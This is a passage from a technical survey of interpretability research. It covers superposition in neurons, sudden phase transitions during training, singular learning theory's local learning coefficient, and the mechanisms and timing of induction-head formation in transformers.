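Evidence from neurons' outputs is more informative. Because a neuron's output vector is fixed, a neuron that did two unrelated jobs in superposition would contribute to both each time it fired, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted part. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron contributes "John" in both cases.

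They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This suggests that a model could know more facts than it has neurons, without arbitrary packing, by using a different combination of related neurons for each fact. A thousand neurons with separate meanings form about 166 million different groups of three.

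Whether this counts as superposition depends partly on the definition. If three meaningful neurons together represent a scientist, the directions for different scientists overlap, and there can be more scientists than neurons. That meets the usual definition, as do the overlapping directions that Prieto and colleagues found for related words. Cammarata disputes a narrower claim, that networks pack unrelated features together simply because they rarely occur at the same time.

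### Crowded streams and roomy layers

Much of the apparent conflict may arise because researchers look at different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical well-trained transformer, but not among the neurons of its MLP blocks. The residual stream has much more need for compression because every layer writes to it. Superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and Linsefors doubts that error correction would be worthwhile. Goodfire researchers also found fewer active components than neurons in the MLP blocks when they split a language model's weights into separate components.

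On this view, Liu, Liu and Gore can be right about overlapping vectors at the output while Cammarata is right about most neurons. Methods that look for directions in the residual stream would also still be useful, because the residual stream has no neurons to inspect. But this view is an argument about what networks can feasibly do, and the networks that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained show that neurons can share work successfully when the loss rewards it.

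### What later layers read

Researchers could distinguish the two accounts by testing whether later layers use a feature that exists only as a combination of neurons that also have other functions. Labelling more neurons is unlikely to settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what a label may cover.

To test whether the car feature really spreads into dog neurons, a researcher could find the combination of dog neurons from which a probe can read "car" and remove the component along it from the activation, leaving any dedicated car neurons unchanged. If the network stores "car" there, later car detectors should weaken more than they do when an equally large component is removed in a random direction. If the apparent car signal is a by-product of shapes that cars and dogs share, the detectors should hardly change once the researcher has controlled for those shapes. Applying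 the test to a large random sample of features would give an estimate of how common packing is, which a few striking circuits can't provide.

This test would show that the network packs features together, but not whether the features that share a neuron are unrelated. To test that, researchers could train the same network several times from different random weights. If the pairing is accidental, two features that share a neuron in one run should rarely share one in the next. In a network with 10,000 neurons, the chance would be about 1 in 10,000. It would be somewhat higher if training favours pairs that seldom occur together, but only somewhat, because most pairs seldom do. If features share a neuron because the network treats them as similar, the same pairs, such as cats and cars, should recur across runs.

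## Why do some internal structures appear suddenly during training?

Gradient descent changes a network's weights in small steps, and many structures inside the network form gradually. Others form within a short stretch of training, after a long period in which little seems to happen. Researchers often call these sudden changes phase transitions.

### A term from physics

In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in the large-scale properties of a system as a condition such as temperature varies smoothly. At normal pressure, water is liquid at 99 °C and vapour at 101 °C. The definition concerns the state the system settles into at each temperature, regardless of how long it takes to get there. The change is perfectly sharp only in a system with infinitely many particles.

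Interpretability researchers use the term "phase change" for an abrupt change in a network's internal structure as training time, the amount of data or another condition varies smoothly. In diagrams of the toy models of superposition, the borders between storing and dropping a feature fit the physicists' definition fairly well, because each point represents a fully trained model. Changes over training time fit it badly, because the step at which a structure forms depends on the learning rate and the starting weights. Similarly, ice in a warm room has no critical melting time, since how long it takes to melt depends on the size of the block and how cold it was.

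The looser use is misleading when it suggests that one theory explains every sudden change. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) applies this vocabulary to abilities that appear only in larger models, to abrupt changes within one training run, and to the point after which training refines the weights of a circuit for a new fact but keeps its layout. The looser use is also misleading when the suddenness depends on the time axis. Researchers often use a logarithmic axis, on which a change between steps 8,500 and 17,000 looks as quick as one between steps 100 and 200.

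### Jumps that come from the metric

Some jumps may not be in the network at all. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about emergent abilities, which seem to be absent in small language models and present in large ones. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability $p$, and the answer counts only if all $K$ tokens are right. If the errors are independent, the accuracy is

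$$p^K.$$

As the chance $p$ of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, accuracy on a ten-token answer goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. A model with 0.1% accuracy will usually score zero on a 100-question test.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how the ability is measured, using arithmetic problems and the GPT-3 family. Performance improved smoothly with model size when the score counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, and with more test questions even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing. The paper also produced an "emergent" ability in simple image-compressing networks by counting only the images whose error fell below a cutoff.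 It concludes that some reported emergent abilities are illusions, but doesn't claim that all are.

Other papers found jumps that remain under a smoother metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on two sets of exam questions began to improve only once the pre-training loss fell below a certain value, even when measured by the probability of the correct answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition from different random seeds and scored them by their largest loss on any token, a continuous metric. The runs still fell into separate clusters. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to how Schaeffer's team screened BIG-Bench for jumps, because four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the team's threshold.

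Internal measurements provide more direct evidence because attention patterns and weight matrices don't have to be scored as right or wrong. In the toy model of superposition, the loss stays level for a while and then drops as the feature directions rearrange. But internal measurements can also distort gradual changes. An attention head uses a softmax to turn scores into attention, so if one token's score rises steadily from 2 to 4 to 6 while 100 other tokens stay at 0, its share of the attention goes from 7% to 35% to 80%.

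Agreement between several measures helps confirm a jump only if the measures are reasonably independent. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous statistics, including word length and vocabulary, but a model that starts to use longer words will also change its vocabulary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump persists when the metric, test data or prompt changes, and whether it has an underlying mechanism.

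### Flat directions around a minimum

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which offers a reason for real jumps. The theory starts from the shape of the loss around a solution. Networks usually have degenerate minima, where some changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged, rather than bowl-shaped minima, where moving the weights in any direction raises it.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$, and is trained to return the input unchanged. The loss is zero wherever $ab = 1$, so $(a, b) = (2, 0.5)$ and $(4, 0.25)$ are equally good, and the minima form a curve.

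To measure degeneracy, let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and leaving out a logarithmic factor that appears in some cases,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. With one weight and a loss of $w^2$, the permitted weights lie between $-\sqrt\varepsilon$ and $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. A loss of $w^4$ is flatter near zero and gives $\lambda = 1/4$. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. In the two-weight network, the permitted region is a strip along the curve, with a width proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda$ is again $1/2$. A bowl in $d$ dimensions gives $\lambda = d/2$, so a two-dimensional bowl would give 1.

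Halving the permitted error shrinks the volume by a factor of $2^\lambda$, which is 4 if $\lambda = 2$ and about 1,000 if $\lambda = 10$. A solution with a high $\lambda$ therefore requires the weights to be set more exactly, which is why researchers treat $\lambda$ as a measure of complexity.

### Accuracy against volume

The theory describes Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting $w$ of the weights instead of picking one. After $n$ training examples, this posterior probability is proportional to $e^{-nL(w)}$ times a prior, where $L(w)$ is the average loss.

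To find the total probability around one solution, add up $e^{-nL(w)}$ over the nearby settings. If the solution's own loss is $L$, only settings within about $1/n$ of $L$ contribute much, since the exponential makes the others negligible. Their volume is proportional to $(1/n)^\lambda$, so the total is roughly $e^{-nL}\,n^{-\lambda}$. The free energy $F$ is minus the logarithm of this total:

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n.$$

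The solution with the lowest free energy gets most of the probability. Free energy has one term that penalises inaccuracy and another that penalises complexity, but the inaccuracy term grows much faster with $n$.

Suppose solution A has $L = 0.11$ and $\lambda = 2$, while solution B is slightly more accurate but much more complex, with $L = 0.10$ and $\lambda = 10$. B is preferred when $0.01n > 8\log n$, which, with natural logarithms, happens once $n$ exceeds about 7,100.

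| Examples $n$ | $F$ for A | $F$ for B | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 123.8 | 169.1 | A |
| 7,100 | 798.7 | 798.7 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 1,118.4 | 1,092.1 | B |

The switch is fast because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in $F$. With 6,600 examples, A is about 78 times as probable as B, but with 7,600, B is about 90 times as probable as A, even though neither solution has changed. This is close to what physicists call a phase transition, with the number of examples in place of temperature.

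### Pentagons and hexagons

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory on a model small enough to calculate $\lambda$ exactly. The model stores six features in two dimensions, and exactly one feature is active on each input. Possible arrangements include a pentagon, which drops one feature, and a hexagon, which keeps all six.

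The model has 18 parameters: 12 weights and 6 biases. Rotating the hexagon doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 directions that do, so $\lambda = 17/2 = 8.5$. In the pentagon, the two weights and the bias of the dropped feature can also vary a little without changing the loss. That leaves 14 directions and gives $\lambda = 7$. The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon (0.0482 versus 0.0687), so it should be favored when there is enough data.

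The paper's free-energy calculation puts the switch at about 600 examples, close to the 600 to 700 that Chen and colleagues found when they sampled from the posterior. The two-term formula with these values gives only about 445, presumably because the terms it omits still matter at such small $n$.

These Bayesian transitions differ from dynamical ones, in which a single training run moves from near one arrangement to settle near another while the number of examples stays fixed. With 1,000 examples, ordinary training lingered at the polygon arrangements, and the estimated $\lambda$ rose each time the loss dropped. But no run went from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the hexagon has a much higher posterior probability at that number of examples. The two may be too far apart, or weights with a high loss may lie between them.

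A Bayesian transition can therefore exist without a counterpart in training. Chen and colleagues conjecture that every dynamical transition has an underlying Bayesian one. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they saw and is inconclusive for two. They started many of the runs close to a four-cornered arrangement to make the early plateaus easier to see, and a run from ordinary random weights might develop differently.

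### Lingering near saddle points

Gradient descent differs from Bayesian sampling, where the posterior compares all solutions, however distant. It follows one path, and each step depends only on the slope at the current weights, so a large volume of good weights elsewhere doesn't affect where it goes.

Another account explains plateaus and drops in the loss by the slope of the loss surface alone. At a saddle point, the surface is level but falls away in some directions, like a mountain pass. Training slows near a saddle point because the slope is small, and speeds up once it has moved far enough down one side.

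The two-weight network shows how this works. Train it to multiply its input by a strength $s$, with loss $\tfrac12(s - ab)^2$, and start both weights at the same small value. With very small steps, the product $u = ab$ follows

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s - u).$$

The loss has zero slope at $u = 0$, although this is not its minimum. From a small starting value $u_0$, the product grows exponentially at first and takes about $\log(s/u_0)/(2s)$ to get halfway to its target. For $s = 1$, this time is 3.5 if $u_0$ is a thousandth and 6.9 if it is a millionth. The climb from 10% to 90% takes 2.2 in both cases. Smaller starting weights make the change look more sudden because the wait is longer but the climb takes the same time.

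If another pair of weights learns a second, independent pattern in the data with a strength of 0.2, that pair gets halfway at a time of about 30. The loss in this case drops twice. Between the drops is a long plateau, while training stays near a saddle point where the network has learned only the first pattern. This behavior is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics, and Chen and colleagues trace it to work on deep linear networks, which stack many such multiplications. Simon and colleagues count these networks among the solvable cases that could be as useful to deep learning as the hydrogen atom was to physics. Researchers have proved similar results for a few simple non-linear models, and alternating gradient flows are an attempt to extend the theory further.

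The saddle explanation doesn't depend on the number of examples, and the plateaus would occur even with unlimited data. Changing the starting weights and the size of the dataset separately could therefore distinguish the two accounts. If saddles cause the delay, smaller starting weights should lengthen it. If free energy determines the outcome, adding data should change which solution the network ends up with. Both accounts could be true, since the saddle account mainly concerns timing and the free energy account concerns which solution is better supported. In the toy model, both kinds of transition involve the same polygons.

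### Stages in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such stages in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no MLP blocks. They estimated $\lambda$ throughout training and placed a stage boundary wherever the estimate briefly levelled off. Then they looked for changes in the model within each stage.

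| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads and gets better at using context |
| After 17,000 | None found |

Other random seeds gave similar stages. The match is suggestive, but the team chose the boundaries first and then searched among many possible changes. Something will change during most intervals while a model is still learning, so comparing these boundaries with arbitrarily placed ones would be a stronger test. The team presents the link as preliminary and leaves the question of causation to future work.

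They also found that less visible changes preceded the abrupt ones. During the second stage, the heads that later made up the induction circuit began to write to and read from a shared part of the residual stream, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs had measurably changed.

In the third stage, the estimated $\lambda$ fell, which neither account of sudden change predicted. Deep linear networks learn increasingly complex approximations as they pass from saddle to saddle, and the standard free-energy transition, like the one from A to B, also raises $\lambda$. The estimate fell much further in a second transformer, which Hoogland and colleagues trained to fit straight-line relationships to examples in its input. During that fall, between steps 40,000 and 320,000, many of the weights that rescale the transformer's final activations went to zero. This made the output insensitive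 to other weights, which may explain part of the fall.

The formula allows for such simplification, because lowering $\lambda$ at the same loss lowers $F$. The simplification may be related to grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. But nobody has fully explained these stages.

### One head at a time

A change in $\lambda$ doesn't show what the network has learned, because $\lambda$ is one number for the whole model. Learning a list of phrases might raise it as much as learning an algorithm.

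In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) narrowed the measurement to a single attention head by varying only that head's weights. In the same kind of two-layer model, the heads' curves were similar early in training and then diverged. When the researchers grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the types of head they had identified from behaviour. In the second layer, heads that carry out a simple algorithm, such as induction or bracket matching, ended with lower values than heads that had memorised common phrases. Among the memorising heads, those that had memorised more phrases had higher values.

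They also changed the data used for the measurement. Two induction heads had almost the same value on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher value on computer code, so they predicted that it had specialised in patterns common in code. Consistent with this, when they removed each head in turn, the predictions that worsened most without this one involved more punctuation and special characters. The refined coefficient therefore helped them decide where to look, but they still needed other methods to identify what each head does.

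### How far the sampler wanders

All these estimates for transformers rely on a sampler, because no one can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a network of that kind. The standard method, from *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), starts at the trained weights $w^*$ and takes noisy gradient steps, with a pull of strength $\gamma$ back towards the start. It then compares the average loss along the way with the loss at $w^*$:

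$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss} - L(w^*)\big),$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampler favours a low loss. If many directions are flat, the sampler can wander without raising the loss much, and the estimate is low.

Researchers can check the method on deep linear networks, whose true coefficients are known, and it is accurate in some of these cases. They have no known coefficients to check against for transformers, and Wang and colleagues trust only the relative order of their values. The definition also assumes that $w^*$ is a minimum, which is unlikely midway through training.

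*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that estimates for the same trained model varied by orders of magnitude with $\gamma$ and the step size, and advises keeping both constant in any comparison. This is sensible, but a step size that suits one stage of training may not suit another, so part of a curve's shape could come from the sampler. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that the standard sampler can give plausible but wrong values without warning, whereas a version that adapts its steps to each weight fails visibly. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) recommends measuring at several distances from $w^*$ to see which patterns persist. In November 2026, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* still chose its sampler settings by trying many combinations, and left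 the reliability of this procedure to future work.

### A bracket circuit in a billion-parameter model

Also in November, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compared this geometry with a known circuit for closing nested brackets in the right order. The circuit is in Pythia-1B, a language model with 154 public training snapshots. Using interventions alone, they identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLP blocks as the circuit. As a check, they removed the part of the activations that tracks the open brackets. Accuracy fell from 61% to 15%, while removing random parts of the same size hardly affected it.

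The standard sampler failed at this scale. With the usual settings and the smaller of two step sizes, it moved a typical weight by about three times the weight's own size, and no run stayed in the region where the model's predictions were preserved. Most of the estimates of $\lambda$ were negative, which is impossible for the true value. When the pull was strong enough to keep the sampler in that region, the loss no longer affected where the sampler went. Ji and colleagues therefore restricted the weight changes to that region directly. They also measured each component's Fisher trace, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to small random changes in the component's weights.

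In the finished model, components with higher estimated $\lambda$ tended to change the predictions more when removed, with a rank correlation of 0.64. During training, changes in a component's Fisher trace tracked changes in the effect of removing it, with a median correlation of 0.51. But replacing the component's own removal effect with the typical effect across the model only lowered the correlation to 0.50. Most of the agreement during training therefore reflects a trend shared by the whole model and can't be used to locate a particular circuit.

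A count of the directions that the data fix, which is conceptually closer to $\lambda$, was more specific to each component. It tracked changes in the removal effect fairly well outside the circuit (correlation 0.47) but hardly at all inside it (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that are already fixed, so the count doesn't rise. If this holds for other circuits, a researcher who tracked only $\lambda$ could miss much of a circuit's growth.

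The study tests whether geometry and mechanism agree. It doesn't test whether geometry explains sudden change, because Pythia-1B learns to match brackets gradually and only partially. The agreement was mostly confined to the artificial bracket strings used to identify the circuit, where the correlation was 0.64. For brackets in natural text, it was 0.16.

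## Why do induction heads form?

Induction heads are the best-studied example of a structure that appears suddenly during training. The circuit behind them is small enough to write out by hand, and it forms so early that researchers can retrain models many times to find out what affects it.

### From "A B … A" to B

Suppose a model has to predict the next token after "A B … A". An induction head should raise the probability of B. But at first the residual stream at B's position contains only "B", so nothing connects it to the second A. An attention head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head, attends from each position to the token just before it and copies that token into the residual stream at the current position. B's position then holds both "B" and "preceded by A". At the second A, the induction head matches "A" against "preceded by A", attends to B's position and copies "B"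 towards the output.

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, wrote down weights that do this. Let $e_A$ be the vector for token A, $p_t$ the vector for position $t$, and $u_B$ the output vector that sets the score for B. Each head has a matrix $K$ that determines where it attends and a matrix $V$ that determines what it copies. For all tokens and positions, three products must be larger than they would be for mismatched pairs:

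$$p_t^\top K_1\, p_{t-1}, \qquad e_A^\top K_2 V_1\, e_A, \qquad u_B^\top V_2\, e_B.$$

The first makes the earlier head attend to the previous token. The second makes the later head detect the earlier head's output, and the third makes copying B raise the score for B. The matrix $V_1$ can even be random, provided that $K_2$ is fitted to its output.

In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues found evidence of another design, in which the earlier head attends to the first A and copies its position to the second A. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there.

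### A bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

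Induction heads formed in the same period, which was also when the loss curve had its only bump. The changes in individual predictions are also consistent with induction heads forming. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

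The shared timing could have a common cause, such as the model learning to combine heads from different layers in general, which would make many other circuits possible. To test the connection, the researchers changed the architecture so that a head could match against a mixture of each token and the one before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma k_j + (1-\sigma)\,k_{j-1},$$

where $k_j$ is the vector that a head uses to match token $j$, and training sets the mixture $\sigma$ for each head. A head with this change doesn't need a previous-token head. One-layer models now showed the jump in in-context learning, which they had never done before, and deeper models showed it earlier.

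This shows that the ability to match on the preceding token is enough to produce the jump in a one-layer model, but it is weaker evidence that larger models rely on nothing else. The researchers also removed heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times, and found that almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads. For their full-scale models, they had no such results and only 15 snapshots from training, so a coincidence in timing is less surprising.

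Some heads in large models do more than copy. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that copied random sequences also attended to the right words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another helped with a made-up classification task, in which "March snake" and "July lion" had the same label because each was a month followed by an animal. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the correct category. These heads show that induction can be more abstract than literal copying, but a few examples aren't enough to tell how much of in-context learning it explains.

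### Copying is not the whole of in-context learning

In-context learning also commonly means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. An induction head that only copies tokens can't always do this. For example, it can't complete "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Italy:" because "Rome" isn't in the prompt. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites Yin and Steinhardt's (2025) finding that a different set of heads, called function vector heads, carries out this kind of few-shot learning.

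That result doesn't contradict the 2022 measurements, because those tracked how loss falls over a long text, which is different from few-shot learning. A name that recurs twenty times in a novel contributes to the fall in loss but has little to do with few-shot learning. The result is still evidence against extending the 2022 claim to everything people call in-context learning.

### Why copying can come first

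An induction circuit needs several parts, and each seems useless without the others. But gradient descent can only start building the circuit if improving one part lowers the loss before the others have formed. The theories of formation explain how an untrained circuit can produce a weak gradient that improves one part, which then strengthens the gradient for the next.

Bietti and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of characters based on Shakespeare. Within each string, a given trigger character was always followed by the same character, but that character differed between strings. After a pair's first appearance, two-layer models predicted its second character with 95% to over 99% accuracy, and one-layer models with about 55%.

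They treat each weight matrix as an associative memory, a sum of terms $v_i u_i^\top$ that returns approximately $v_i$ when given $u_i$, as long as the $u_i$ are nearly orthogonal. Gradient descent adds terms of this form. At the start, attention is spread almost evenly, so the second head copies roughly an average of the whole string. When a trigger recurs, that average always includes the right answer, while other characters are no more common in it than usual. Raising the score of every character in the string therefore helps a little, and $V_2$ learns to copy. Attending to the right place helps only after $V_2$ has learned this. When they froze $V_2$ for the first 300 steps, training the attention matrices achieved nothing during that time.

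According to a proof sketch, three gradient steps, on $V_2$, then $K_2$, then $K_1$, are enough to build an induction head in a simplified model. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) adapts this construction to models that represent relative positions by changing the first head's attention matrix.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived the order of learning without choosing it in advance. Their model reads $N$ item-label pairs, then an item whose label it must give. They proved that under idealised conditions training changes only 19 combinations of the weights, however large the model is. In experiments, three of these grew large: $\gamma$, which copies the label to the output, $\beta$, which matches the items, and $\alpha$, which makes each label attend to the item before it. Training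 these three alone produced almost the same loss curve as training the full model.

The model can learn to match items before it has a previous-token head because an untrained first layer still leaves a faint trace of each item at its label. If the layer averages everything up to each position, the third item has a weight of 1/6 at its own label, which is the sixth token, and 1/8 at the next label. It has no weight at earlier labels. The trace is therefore strongest at the correct label, and $\beta$ can use it.

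Muşat and colleagues proved that when only these three parameters can change, $\gamma$ always emerges first, then $\beta$, then $\alpha$. The time for $\gamma$ to emerge is proportional to $N$, and the time for each of the other two is proportional to $N^2$, so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples the total time. Learning takes this long because both signals are weak. The correct label makes up about $1/N$ of what the second head copies, and the trace of its item is also of order $1/N$. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (Reddy, 2024) had already described an induction head with three corresponding parameters, but it set the attention scores directly. Muşat and colleagues derive such parameters from training the full weight matrices.

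The order in which these heads form in artificial tasks may not carry over to language models. In the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, previous-token heads formed before induction heads. Previous-token heads are probably useful on their own in natural text, since knowing the last two tokens helps to predict the next. In the artificial tasks, they are useful only as part of the induction circuit.

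### Finding each token's parent

In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) studied a more general task in which each token depends on at most one earlier token, its parent. The pattern of parents is the same in every sequence, but the probabilities linking parent and child differ between sequences. If the parent is always the previous token, the sequence is a Markov chain, and solving the task requires an induction head that averages over the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

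They proved that the gradient on the first layer's attention is strongest towards the parent. For the parent, its strength is proportional to the $\chi^2$-mutual information between the two tokens,

$$\sum_{s,s'} \frac{P(s,s')^2}{P(s)\,P(s')} - 1,$$

averaged over sequences, apart from a small error. This is zero if the tokens are independent and grows as they become more closely related.

Suppose there are two symbols, and each token repeats the previous one with probability 0.9 in half of the sequences and 0.1 in the other half. The pull towards the previous token is then proportional to 0.64. The pull towards the token two places back is positive in the first half and equally negative in the second, so it averages zero. The pull towards the token three places back is proportional to 0.41. The general result follows from the data processing inequality, by which passing information through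 an intermediate step can't increase it. A more distant ancestor affects a token only through its parent, so the pull towards the parent is stronger, and it remains stronger as training continues.

The first layer therefore comes to attend almost entirely to the parent, and the loss approaches the lowest possible value as sequences get longer. But the training procedure in this proof trains the first layer before the second, so the proof doesn't show which layer would learn first in ordinary training. For tokens with several parents, Nichani and colleagues found that trained models assign a separate head to each parent, but they have not proved that training leads to this result. The difficulty is explaining how heads that start out alike come to specialise.

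Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on Markov chains with two to eight symbols and found that the models learned simpler strategies first. The models began with uniform guesses, then predicted each symbol according to how common it was in the sequence, and only later used what had followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. In the sequence A B A B A A B A, five of the eight symbols are A, so the second strategy gives A a 62.5% probability of coming next. The third strategy counts what followed each earlier A. B did so three times out of four, so this strategy gives B a probability of 75%. Models may learn the second strategy before the third because it needs only an average over the sequence, not a previous-token head.

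These results cover different simplified models:

| Result | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues: three gradient steps build the circuit | Most matrices frozen at random values, unlimited data, a chosen order of steps |
| Muşat and colleagues: only 19 combinations of weights change | Weights that start at zero, unlimited data with no preferred directions, each layer's output stored separately |
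| Muşat and colleagues: the order and timing of the three parameters | Only three trainable parameters, orthogonal inputs, a query that always refers to the last pair |
| Nichani and colleagues: the first layer finds the parent | Two trainable matrices, trained one after the other, unlimited data, long sequences with few symbols |
| Edelman and colleagues: two steps of gradient descent | A simplified linear transformer, chains with two symbols |

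These results show that gradient descent can find the circuit for an induction head through a series of small improvements, without relying on luck to assemble all the parts. They don't prove that a standard transformer trained on text will form one.

### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

The proofs explain how the parts start to form, but an experiment can test which of them cause the jump. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called clamping, which holds chosen activations at their correct values throughout training. If a clamped part was causing the delay, the rest of the circuit should form more smoothly.

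Their two-layer attention-only model received two labelled pictures of handwritten characters and had to label a third picture from one of the same two classes. The labels changed in every sequence, so memorising them did not help. The model's accuracy stayed at 50% for a long time, while it chose between the two labels in the sequence, and then rose quickly to 99.99%.

| Clamped during training | Left to learn | Loss curve |
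|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Previous-token attention | The rest of the circuit | Much the same |
| All of layer 1 | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Layer 1 and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Layer 1 and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
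| Layer 1 and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact to produce the jump. One copies the previous token in the first layer, one does the matching in the second layer, and one copies the label to the output. Earlier accounts mostly overlooked the third because copying seemed easy.

A product of three numbers shows the same effect. Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ all start at 0.01 and are trained with the loss $\tfrac12(1 - abc)^2$. Each number's gradient is proportional to the product of the other two, so all three barely move at first, and $abc$ takes about 99 units of time to get halfway to its target of 1. With $c$ fixed at 1 it takes 4.6, and with both $b$ and $c$ fixed at 1 it takes 0.7 and has no plateau. The saddle-point explanation of sudden change is the same as for the two-weight network, but with three factors instead of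 two.

The division also explains how the data affect when the circuit forms. Increasing the number of classes slowed only the learning of matching, and increasing the number of labels slowed only the learning of copying, but either change delayed the whole circuit. The researchers suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models for the same reason.

Every head in the second layer became an induction head to some degree. The strongest could reach 98% accuracy alone, and so could the others together without it. Removing almost any single head therefore made no visible difference, so a researcher who removed them one at a time would badly underestimate what induction heads do. Each head could learn the task when it was the only one available, but the model learned faster with more heads.

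### Predicting when they form

Aoyama and colleagues looked for a formula that would predict the timing in language models before training starts. They varied the batch size $B$ (the number of texts the model sees per update) and the context size $C$ (the number of tokens per text). Induction heads formed after about

$$U = \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

updates. Model size made no significant difference, and the study included models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

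With a context of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts about 2,800 updates for a batch of 16 and 780 for a batch of 512. The larger batch needs fewer updates but about nine times as many tokens, 410 million compared with 46 million. Predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. The correlation would be high even if the formula predicted the number of updates rather poorly, because both token counts are the number of updates multiplied by $B$ and $C$.

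Muşat and colleagues proved that a longer context delays induction heads. Their result seems to contradict the formula because it isolates one effect of context length. A longer context makes the right token harder to find, but in ordinary text it also provides more tokens per update and more repeated pairs to learn from. The proof assumes unlimited data and counts only one prediction per sequence, which leaves only the added difficulty.

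Whether induction heads form at all, as opposed to when, depends on repetition. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text and varied how often a token that has already appeared with a successor appears again (the frequency, $f$) and how often the same successor then follows (the reliability, $r$). Induction heads formed when $r$ was above roughly $0.156\,f^{-0.378}$. If 10% of tokens are such repeats, the same successor has to follow about 37% of the time, and if only 1% are, about 89% of the time. Reliability matters more, presumably because copying an unreliable successor often makes the prediction worse.

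Repetition alone was not enough. When neighbouring tokens in the underlying text were independent, induction heads did not form by the main measure even with both quantities at 90%, though other measures showed partial induction. Near the boundary, a skewed vocabulary with a few very common words helped, as it does in natural language. Chan and colleagues (2022) had found that a similar skew let image classifiers both learn from context and store information in their weights. Reddy reproduced these kinds of data effects in a minimal attention-only network.

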